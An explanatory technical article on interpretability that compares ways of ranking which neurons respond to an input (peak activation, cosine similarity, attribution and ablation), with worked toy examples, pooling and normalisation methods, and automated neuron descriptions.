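# Which Neurons Respond to an Input: Peak Activation, Cosine Similarity and Attribution Compared

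## Three questions behind "which neurons respond?"

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The last list is the output, such as a score for every word that could come next in a text. Interpretability researchers study the lists in between to find out which numbers matter for a given input. They have to rank the numbers because there are too many to inspect. Just six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model from Meta, contain 86,016 neurons, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026).

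"This neuron responds to this input" can mean three things, which often identify different neurons. It can mean that the neuron produces a large number, called its activation. It can mean that the input resembles the pattern in the neuron's weights, which researchers measure with cosine similarity. Or it can mean that the network's output would change without the neuron, which researchers assess with an attribution score or an experiment.

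### Neurons, layers and other units

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with incoming values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets a sum of 0.666 and outputs it unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a negative sum and outputs zero.

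Most language models today use the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other tokens to this vector, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) adds the result of a computation on each token separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update as r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾, where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the residual stream after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

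The neurons of a transformer are in the MLP block. The block multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinearity to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. Each coordinate of the longer vector is one neuron. Its input weights, from the first matrix, determine when it fires, and its output weights, from the second, determine what it adds to the stream.

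Many recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through the nonlinearity and multiplies the result by the other. Such a neuron has two input weight vectors, so it is less obvious which direction it responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, derive that for strong activations this direction is approximately the sum of the two vectors when the activation is positive and their difference when it is negative. They therefore count each neuron as two units, one per sign.

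"Unit" is a broader term for any internal quantity that has one number per input or per token. In image networks, the usual unit is a channel, the output of one filter that slides across the picture, with an activation at every position. (Some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in a channel; Feucht and Bau mention the disagreement.) A unit can also be a direction, a vector in a layer's activation space that researchers take to stand for some property of the input. The direction's activation is the projection of the layer's activation vector onto it.

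We need directions because some layers have no natural neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word vectors. If you apply an invertible linear transformation to all the vectors and its inverse to the weights that come next, the model computes the same thing even though every coordinate has changed. The original coordinates were therefore not special, and the same is true of the residual stream. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the nonlinearity breaks this symmetry by acting on each coordinate separately, and the paper uses the word "neuron" only for such coordinates.

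The remaining kind of unit is a feature learned by a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates a layer's activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) writes this as x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction and each f(x) is the activation of the corresponding SAE feature, which is zero for most features on most inputs. The paper's dictionaries were trained on a layer of 512 neurons and have between 512 and 131,072 features. In these SAEs, a feature's activation is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so researchers can rank SAE features with the same measures they use for neurons.

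### Strength, direction and dependence

The easiest question to answer is how strongly a unit fires, since this only requires running the network and recording the unit's activation. The unit has a separate activation at each token in a text or position in an image, so researchers often keep only the largest value, called the peak activation.

Whether the input x points along the unit's direction w depends only on the angle between them. Cosine similarity measures this by dividing the dot product of the two vectors by the product of their lengths, cos(w, x) = w·x / (‖w‖ ‖x‖). It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For a ReLU neuron with no additive constant (no "bias"), the activation is ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(w, x) whenever that product is positive, so a neuron can fire strongly because the input matches its weights well or because its weights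 are large.

Neither quantity involves anything that happens after the unit. To find out whether the output depends on the unit, a researcher first has to choose a target, the output number to explain. An attribution is a score for how much the unit contributed to the target on that input. Shilov and colleagues use the log probability of the model's highest-ranked token as the target. They multiply each neuron's activation by the derivative of the target with respect to that activation, take the absolute value, and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. This score estimates the neuron's effect on the target. Ablation tests the effect directly by replacing the activation with a baseline value such as zero, running the rest of the network again and measuring how far the target moves.

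Two surveys make roughly the same distinction. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats activation size as a lightweight heuristic for a first screening, because a later layer may cancel a strongly active feature. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) separates methods that compare a neuron's activations with a concept from methods that intervene. It divides the interventions into those that change the input and observe the neuron, and those that change the neuron and observe the output.

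*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) also gives evidence that the distinction matters in practice. The researchers sampled 100 SAE features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the feature's output direction most promotes. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that are in this list. The output score measures whether the listed tokens become more likely when the feature is turned up on a neutral prompt. One feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is about 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, so a researcher who chose features by the tokens that activate them would have missed it. Features rarely scored high on both measures; input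 scores were high in early layers and output scores in late ones. The output score describes what a feature can do when someone turns it up, which is not quite the same as what it contributed to a particular prediction.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) offers a plausible reason: some features describe the input ("apple"), some belong to intermediate processing, and some describe the coming output ("open mouth"), possibly all within one layer. Looking only at inputs is a poor way to understand a feature that represents an output.

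### A network small enough to check by hand

Take the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and three ReLU neurons without biases. The output is the sum of the three activations, each multiplied by an output weight.

| Neuron | Input weights | Activation | Cosine with x | Output weight | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 4×3 + 2×4 = 20 | 20 / (4.472×5) = 0.894 | 0.1 | 20×0.1 = 2 |
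| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5 | 5 / (1×5) = 1.0 | 0.2 | 5×0.2 = 1 |
| C | (0, 2) | 0×3 + 2×4 = 8 | 8 / (2×5) = 0.8 | 1.5 | 8×1.5 = 12 |

The output is 2 + 1 + 12 = 15. Neuron A ranks first by activation, B by cosine similarity, and C by contribution. A has the highest activation mainly because its weight vector is long, with a length of 4.472 against 1 for B. B has a perfect cosine similarity with the input but adds only 1 to the output. C has the lowest cosine similarity of the three but supplies 80% of the output. Setting each neuron's activation to zero in turn gives the same contributions as the last column, since the output falls from 15 to 13 without A, to 14 without B, and to 3 without C. The agreement is exact only because this output is a plain weighted sum of the activations, and it would generally not be exact if more nonlinear layers followed.

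Rescaling a neuron's weights can also change its activation without changing what the network computes. Dividing A's input weights by ten, to (0.4, 0.2), and multiplying its output weight by ten, to 1, lowers its activation on x from 20 to 2 and moves it from first to last in the activation ranking. Its cosine is still 0.894, its contribution is still 2, and the network's output is the same for every possible input. To that extent, the raw activations of different neurons are not directly comparable.

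Comparing neurons on a fixed input, as we have done so far, is easy to confuse with finding the inputs that make a fixed neuron fire most. Much work on neurons does the latter. Feucht and Bau trace this approach to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed searching for the input of a given length that maximises a neuron's activation. For neuron B and length 5, that input is x = (3, 4), because its cosine with B is 1, the highest possible value. Yet B ranks last among the neurons that fire on x. A list of the inputs that most activate each neuron therefore doesn't show which neurons respond most to a particular input.

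### When one neuron has several meanings

All of this assumes that neurons are sensible units to rank, but a neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it stands for more than one thing. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

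The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, an input that contains one feature looks as if it also contained a little of the others, which is called interference. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sparser features occur together less often, so interference between them adds less to the network's error.

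A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and guesses among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

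Researchers still dispute how bad this is for neurons as units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares a sample of SAE features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron has a correlation of 0.3 or less. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 transcoders, which are learned sparse stand-ins for an MLP block, and found that features that closely copy a single neuron make up over half of all feature activations in late layers. The two studies examine different models and different parts of the network, and the first counts features while the second counts activations. The neuron-like features are a minority of the dictionary, but they fire more than ten times as often as the rest. Arora and colleagues find that circuits, the small sets of units behind a particular behaviour, can be as sparse in neurons as in SAE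 features.

How strongly a neuron fires also matters. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on Gemma 3 4B, the inputs that activated a neuron most were about as coherent as a transcoder feature's, but inputs sampled from the neuron's whole activation range were less coherent. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts tend to activate a neuron within different ranges, with little overlap. A moderate activation may therefore reflect a different concept from the peak, rather than a weaker version of the same one.

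The result of every measure depends on the choice of unit. A high activation of the cat-and-car neuron doesn't show whether the picture contains a cat or a car. If a weight vector blends two patterns, its cosine with either pattern alone will be moderate. For example, weights (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.707 with both (5, 0) and (0, 5). An attribution score combines all of a neuron's roles, and ablation removes them all at once. In the small network, neuron B contributes 1 of the 15. But B's weight vector, (0.6, 0.8), is also a direction in the input space, and x lies entirely along it. Removing that direction from the input sets all three neurons to zero, so the direction accounts for the full 15.

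## Recording activations and taking the peak

To rank units by how strongly they fire, a researcher chooses a point in the network to record, runs the input through the network once, reduces each unit's values over the tokens to a single score (pooling), and sorts the units by that score. The recording point and the pooling rule can both change which units rank highest.

### Where to record

A neuron in a gated MLP produces several numbers before it affects the residual stream. *Kolpona* (2026), a system that rewrites individual neurons in models that generate hardware code, gives the vector that neuron i adds to the stream as

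Δᵢ(x) = uᵢ · silu(gᵢ·x) · (pᵢ·x)

Here g and p are the neuron's gate and up weight vectors, which both act on the input, and u is its output weight vector. The function silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is smooth and similar to ReLU. A researcher can record the gate sum g·x before the nonlinearity, the gate value after it, the product of the gate and up branches, or the layer's output after the down-projection. The down-projection is the matrix that returns the result to the size of the stream.

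Published studies differ in where they record activations. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) records before the nonlinearity, which keeps distinctions that the nonlinearity removes. A ReLU, for example, turns sums of −0.1 and −50 into the same zero. But later layers receive only the zero, so the distinction has no effect on the output. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) records the gate after its nonlinearity. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, also work with gate neurons, on the grounds that the gate determines whether the neuron's output gets through. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, and *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) record the product just before the down-projection.

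The product is usually the best choice for ranking neurons by strength, because it is the number that multiplies u. Suppose one neuron has a gate sum of 4 and an up sum of 0.1, and another has a gate sum of 1 and an up sum of −8. Their gate values after the nonlinearity are 3.93 and 0.73, so a ranking by gate value puts the first neuron well ahead. But their products are 0.39 and −5.85, so if their output vectors are equally long, the second neuron adds about 15 times as much to the stream.

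Individual neurons can't be read from activations recorded after the down-projection, because the matrix has summed their contributions. Recording there suits units that are directions, or SAE features trained on the layer's output.

### From one value per token to one score

Let aⱼ(t) be the activation of unit j at token t of a text with T tokens. To compare the common pooling rules, we can give the small network the four-token text (4, 0), (3, 4), (4.5, 0), (4, 0). The network processes each token separately, as an MLP block does. The second token is the input from the previous section.

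| Rule | Score of unit j | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum (peak) | maxₜ aⱼ(t) | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean | (1/T) Σₜ aⱼ(t) | 17.5 | 3.125 | 2 |
| Last token | aⱼ(T) | 16 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Share of tokens above τ, here τ = 0 | (1/T) × number of t with aⱼ(t) > τ | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Neuron C fires only on the second token. It ranks second by its peak and last by every other rule.

The peak's main strength is that it finds such brief responses. A unit that reaches 10 on one token in a thousand and is 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.01, a tenth of the mean of a unit that stays at 0.1 throughout. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a maximum for this reason. Its probes are small classifiers for detecting harmful content from a model's activations, and taking the highest token score prevents a long harmless text from diluting the signal from a short harmful passage.

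The peak also requires no target, labelled examples or gradient, so a researcher can compute it before deciding what to explain. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of analysis as training-free but data-dependent. If the inputs don't elicit a behaviour, the units behind it stay inactive, and ranking units won't reveal them.

The mean is better when the property of interest runs through the whole text, such as its language, since no single token can dominate the mean. A count of tokens above a threshold ignores how far the unit exceeds the threshold, so it resists outliers but can't distinguish a unit that stays near 0.01 from one that reaches 10. In an image network, where positions take the place of tokens, the maximum indicates whether a channel's pattern occurs anywhere in the picture, while the mean also depends on how much of the picture the pattern fills.

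The argument for using the last token's activations is that, in a language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last has access to the whole input. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses last-token activations to select training examples by their SAE features. In a single comparison, the resulting model scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than a model trained on examples selected using means (2.24% against 1.96%).

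In other results, the best rule varies with the task. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) tested pooled activations from Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model from Alibaba, on several tasks. On banking classification, mean pooling reached 85.4% accuracy, maximum pooling 77.8% and the last token 34.5%. On next-token prediction, the last token reached 91.0%, the mean 53.9% and the maximum 25.6%. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token was best for detecting environmental themes in text, and the maximum was best for social and governance themes. These experiments evaluate whole activation vectors rather than rankings of single units, so they are only indirect evidence here, but they give no reason to expect one rule to suit every purpose.

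The pooling rule should also match how the researcher obtained the unit. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to activations at the last token and then scored texts by the maximum over all tokens. In every case, this was worse than reading the last token. The result doesn't count against maximum pooling in general, because those directions were never fitted to the other tokens.

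Even when activations are recorded at a single token, the result depends on which token is used. *FearCaut-Qwen* compares the last token of the prompt with the first token of the model's answer in a study of emotion in a vision-language model. At layer 0, accuracy was at chance (0.250) on the last prompt token but 0.661 on the first answer token. Accuracy was higher on the answer token because that token encodes the answer, not because layer 0 had computed the emotion.

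Padding can also cause errors. Software often adds dummy tokens to short texts so that it can process several texts together, and a unit may have its highest activation on one of these tokens. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) avoids this by pooling only over the real tokens.

### How the peak misleads

The most common problem is that neurons activate on different scales. Wilam points out that one neuron may ordinarily have activations near 0 and another near 3, and that one may vary by tenths and another by tens. Suppose that on ordinary text neuron A has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 2, while neuron C has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The raw ranking puts A first, even though A's peak of 20 is only one standard deviation above its mean and C's peak of 8 is seven above.

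One sign of this problem is that the same neurons rank highest for unrelated inputs. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most activated neurons for each of several academic subjects. In layer 5, the lists overlapped heavily for nearly all pairs of subjects. They differed more in layers 15 and 25, especially between dissimilar subjects, and the overlap rose again in layer 35. The paper concludes that shallow layers largely hold representations shared by all subjects. That may be right, but neurons that are highly active on any text would produce the same pattern. Comparing each neuron with its own ordinary activity would help distinguish these explanations.

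Units can also rest at a value other than zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), plotted the activations of units inside attention blocks. Most had a symmetric distribution around zero, but a minority did not, and one had two humps, neither of them at zero. A histogram of the unit's activations on ordinary text makes this visible. The usual remedy is to subtract the mean, but for a two-humped unit the mean can fall in the gap between the humps, at a value the unit almost never takes. Pochinkov and colleagues use the most common value instead. (They call it the "peak", which has nothing to do with the maximum.)

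They tested this choice by fixing a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, a small language model, at constant values. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% when each unit was fixed at its most common value, to 49.7% at its mean and to 48.0% at zero. This suggests that the most common value is the closest of the three to "no signal", although the gaps are small and there was no significant difference in a vision model. Subtracting the resting value also reveals responses that don't show up in the peak, such as when a unit that rests at 3 drops to 0 on some token.

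A longer text gives every unit more chances to reach a high value. If a unit's activations were independent draws from a normal distribution, its expected maximum would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean over 10 tokens, 2.5 over 100 and 3.2 over 1,000. Activations on neighbouring tokens are not independent, which slows this growth, but long-tailed distributions speed it up. A correlation between peak and token count across unrelated texts is a sign of this effect. To control for length, researchers can cut the texts into windows of equal length, or compare each peak with the unit's peaks on ordinary texts of the same length.

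Longer texts favour units with rare, large spikes, even when we rank units on a single text and all of them see the same tokens. Suppose a unit's activation jumps to 10 on one token in 500, at random. The chance of at least one jump is 2% in a 10-token text and 86% in a 1,000-token text, so the unit will usually rank near the top on long inputs, whatever they are about.

Signs cause a different kind of error. The silu function never goes below about −0.28, but in a gated neuron the up branch can make the product as large in the negative direction as in the positive. These negative values have their own effects. In an example from *Kolpona*, the sign of the up sum decides which of two tokens the model writes next. Arora and colleagues list the same neuron separately for each sign. For one neuron in layer 31, the positive description is about mentions of specific items, and the negative description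 is about the word "is" before a definition. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) also describes each neuron's positive and negative examples separately.

A unit with activations of 2, 1 and −9 has a signed peak of 2 and an absolute peak of 9, so the two rankings can differ widely. The signed ranking misses the strong negative response, while the absolute ranking captures it but mixes positive and negative activations, which may have unrelated roles. Keeping the maximum and minimum as separate scores avoids both problems.

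Finally, the peak depends on a single token, which may be an outlier. Some tokens, often the first in a text, produce extreme values in particular coordinates, as the section on cosine similarity explains. Researchers should therefore record the position of each peak as well as its height. If many units peak at the same position across many texts, it makes sense to exclude that position and rank again. A less drastic option is to average over short windows before taking the maximum, as one of the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does. This reduces the influence of any one token, but it also dilutes genuine one-token responses.

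### Normalising the scores

Most of these problems call for comparing a unit's activation with a reference. The table below shows the small network's peaks under three normalisations, using invented reference values for each neuron.

| Neuron | Peak | Ordinary mean, deviation | z-score | Highest value on record | Peak ÷ highest | Peak × output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18, 2 | 1 | 25 | 0.80 | 2 |
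| B | 5 | 3, 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.63 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1, 1 | 7 | 20 | 0.40 | 12 |

The raw peaks give the order A, C, B. The z-scores give C, B, A; division by the highest value gives A, B, C; and weighting by output gives C, A, B.

The z-score is (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation on reference inputs. It removes differences between units in resting value and scale, and measures how unusual an activation is for that unit. But a peak is the largest of several values, so it tends to look unusual when the reference consists of single tokens. Over four tokens, a normally distributed unit has an expected peak z-score of 1.03, so A's score of 1 is about what chance would produce.

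If a unit hardly varies, dividing by its tiny σ can also turn a trivial change into a huge score. Wilam sets a minimum for σ to prevent this. Setting the minimum in three different ways changed the results by at most 3.5% of the difference between two draws of the prompts, so the exact value mattered little in that study.

The reference inputs mattered much more. Wilam studied how OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code model, responds to elements of the Python language, and computed a separate mean and deviation for each neuron at 20 kinds of position, defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it stands. With 147,456 neurons, this makes 2.95 million pairs of reference values. For each Python element, Wilam then selected the 5% of neurons with the largest standardised response. With coarser references, the median overlap with the original selection was between 0.73 and 0.87, depending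 on how coarse they were. For many elements, this overlap was lower than the overlap between sets from two fresh draws of prompts. When the reference varies by position, a researcher has to standardise each token's activation before taking the maximum, but the order makes no difference when each unit has a single mean and deviation.

A z-score can also distort comparisons between models. During OpenCoder's training, the ordinary spread of the neurons' activations shrank. As a result, the z-scored response grew for 144 of 169 Python elements, while the raw response fell for 148. Wilam therefore uses z-scores to decide which neurons respond and raw activations to measure how large the response is.

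Percentiles replace an activation with the share of reference values below it. They work for units with skewed or bimodal activations, where a standard deviation is hard to interpret, but they give every value above the reference maximum the same score. *FearCaut-Qwen* uses a related measure, the share of samples in which a neuron is among the top 1% of its layer. This compares a neuron with others in its layer rather than with its own reference values, so it evens out differences between layers but still favours neurons with a large scale.

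Dividing by the unit's highest recorded value puts non-negative activations on a scale from 0 to 1, which is convenient for display. But one unusually high value lowers all of a unit's later scores. In the table, C ranks last only because it once reached 20.

Weighting by output length instead measures how much a neuron writes to the residual stream. The neuron adds its activation a times the vector u, which has length |a| ‖u‖. The ranking therefore doesn't change under the rescaling of weights shown in the previous section. In the small network, the weighted peak equals the contribution to the output, because the output is a single number. In a transformer, a neuron can write a long vector in a direction that has no effect on later layers. In tests by Shilov and colleagues, neither this weighting nor standardisation brought activation scores close to gradient-based ones.

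### Selecting neurons by strength or frequency

Many recent studies choose neurons by activation alone, usually by comparing groups of inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe two that use activation magnitude. One ranks neurons by their average activation on texts in different styles and keeps those that are much more active for the source style than for the target style. The other looks for SAE features involved in reasoning by combining how often and how strongly each feature fires around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore".

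Measuring how often a neuron activates is at least as popular as taking its peak activation. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) records how often each neuron has a positive activation for each emotion in speech, and compares several ways to rank neurons by these rates. The simplest selects the neurons that activate most often for an emotion, but this includes neurons that activate often regardless of emotion. Another measures how much a neuron's rate for one emotion differs from its average rate. A third, activation probability entropy, divides a neuron's rates by their sum and computes the entropy of the result, −Σ p ln p, which is low when the neuron activates mostly for one emotion.

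Entropy also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure how often a neuron fires overall. A neuron with rates of 60%, 3% and 3% for three emotions has an entropy of 0.37, against 1.10 for one that fires equally often for all three. But a neuron that almost never fires, with rates of 0.6%, 0.03% and 0.03%, also has an entropy of 0.37. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps a neuron only if its rate for at least one emotion exceeds a minimum.

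*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* scores each neuron by the difference in how often it fires on recordings of people with and without cognitive impairment. It uses 15 recordings per class and selects the top 0.5% of all MLP neurons in the part of the model that generates text. Neurons that fire equally often for both classes score near zero, however strongly they fire.

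Yamamoto and colleagues object to scoring neurons by how often their activation is positive, for two reasons. The count ignores negative activations, which also carry information. And because it covers all tokens, it suits a property such as language, which nearly every token expresses, better than one such as culture, which may depend on a few words. Their own method scores neurons by gradients instead, but it still needs a rule for pooling scores across tokens, and it takes the maximum.

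*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations across languages, because firing rates also miss differences in strength. A neuron that is always slightly positive in French and always strongly positive in German has the same firing rate in both. The method uses 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text per language. It groups the languages for each neuron and selects the neuron only if the distributions of different groups overlap little.

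## Describing a neuron by its strongest inputs, and what that misses

Ranking the units for an input produces a list of layer and neuron numbers. To interpret it, a researcher needs to know what each unit responds to, and usually finds out by looking at the inputs that activate it most. If a neuron's twenty strongest texts are all about reinforcement learning, the researcher labels it "reinforcement learning". This method takes little compute and the labels are often convincing, but the strongest inputs account for only a small part of what many neurons do.

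### Synthesising the strongest input or finding it in a dataset

Erhan's 2009 method, usually called activation maximisation, constructs the strongest input from scratch. Feucht and Bau give it as

x* = argmax h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h is the neuron's activation, θ is the network's weights and ρ is a fixed length. Without the fixed length, the search would often have no answer, because doubling an input doubles the activation of a ReLU neuron without a bias. For such a neuron in the first layer, the answer is its weight vector rescaled to length ρ, as it was for neuron B in the small network.

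Deeper neurons have no such formula. The researcher starts from an arbitrary image, computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Erhan's searches produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in late ones. On larger networks, the plain search tends to produce noise-like patterns that activate the neuron but mean nothing to a person. Later versions therefore shift and rotate the image at random during the search, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes.

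The alternative is to run a dataset through the network and keep the inputs with the highest activations. These inputs are realistic, but they are limited to what the dataset contains. Each input also has many properties. A photograph of a skier contains snow, a slope, a person and sky, and any of these could be activating the neuron.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether dataset images or synthesised images better help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine vision models. Participants were right about 80% of the time with dataset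 images, and did worse with synthesised images for every model. Larger models and larger training sets didn't make units easier to understand.

### Letting a language model write the description

Reading top examples by hand is too slow for a large model. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 read them for every neuron in GPT-2. GPT-4 received the five text excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly and wrote an explanation, which the researchers scored by how well it predicted the neuron's activations on other excerpts. According to *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons*, only about 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or 1.7%, had an explanation that scored above 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

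In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce applied an improved version to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They cut a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text into excerpts of up to 95 tokens, then ranked the excerpts by each neuron's peak activation, with separate lists for positive and negative values. One neuron's most positive excerpts mention the east coast or the eastern Sierra, and its most negative ones mention places in the Pacific Northwest, so a single list would have missed half of the pattern.

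A language model then received 10 to 20 of the top excerpts, with the most strongly activating tokens highlighted, and wrote a description. The researchers generated 25 descriptions for each list and kept the one that best helped a second model predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts. Scores for the same neuron could differ widely. For one in layer 31, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

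Describing the whole model cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions scored an average of 0.61, against 0.55 for a human expert who had spent 3.6 minutes on each. But each score was based on 25 excerpts, 20 from the top of the neuron's range and five chosen at random. A high score is therefore little evidence that the description holds at moderate activations, and Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions don't represent the neuron's full behaviour. Current tools still focus on the strongest activations. One explanation method on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the units of language models, uses the 24 tokens around the unit's maximum activation.

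### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs

It would be reasonable to ignore a neuron's weaker inputs if most of its influence on the output came from its strongest ones. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each channel to zero in turn and recorded how the network's predictions changed on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

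For channel k and image x, they define the impact as

Iₖ(x) = ½ [ (c(x) − c₋ₖ(x)) / Σc − (L(x) − L₋ₖ(x)) / ΣL ]

Here c is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, L is the loss (a measure of error), and the subscript −k marks the network without the channel. The sums run over all images and use the intact network. A positive impact means that the channel improves the prediction. They then sort the images by the channel's activation, from highest to lowest, and define Top Impact as the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction β of the images:

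TIₖ(β) = (Σ |Iₖ(x)| over the top β of images) / (Σ |Iₖ(x)| over all images)

If every image mattered equally, TIₖ(β) would equal β. We can use the small network to see how much neurons can differ on this measure, if we replace accuracy and loss with the change in the network's output. On the four-token text from the previous section, neuron A has activations of 16, 20, 18 and 16, so its strongest token accounts for 20/70, or 29%, of its effect. Neuron C has activations of 0, 8, 0 and 0, so its strongest token accounts for its entire effect. A description based on the strongest token would be complete for C but would miss most of what A does.

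The channels of ResNet-50 are far more like A than like C:

| Strongest images | Number | First layer | Layer 4 (the last block) | All channels | All channels, relative to an average image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.054% | 0.319% | 0.258% | 8.6 times |
| 0.2% | 100 | 0.319% | 2.007% | 1.522% | 7.6 times |
| 2% | 1,000 | 2.743% | 13.59% | 10.22% | 5.1 times |
| 10% | 5,000 | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% | 3.1 times |
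| 50% | 25,000 | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% | 1.5 times |

MILAN, an earlier automatic method, describes a channel using the 15 images that activate it most strongly, but these account for only about 0.25% of the channel's impact. Even the top 1,000 images leave out nearly 90% of it.

Class size can't fully explain these low shares. A channel that fired most on one class and affected only that class could still have low shares if the class had many more than 15 images. But each ImageNet class has only 50 validation images, so all of that channel's impact would fall within the top 100 images, where the actual average is 1.5%.

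The measure probably understates the importance of the strongest inputs, for two reasons. First, it adds up absolute values, so small effects on thousands of images count towards the total even if they help as often as they hurt. Second, setting a channel to zero changes the output on every image where the channel has its ordinary non-zero activation. If we replace neuron A's activation with its mean of 17.5 instead of zero, the strongest token's share of the effect rises from 29% to 42%. Recomputing the ResNet-50 figures with a mean baseline would be useful, but it is very unlikely to raise the 1.5% to a majority.

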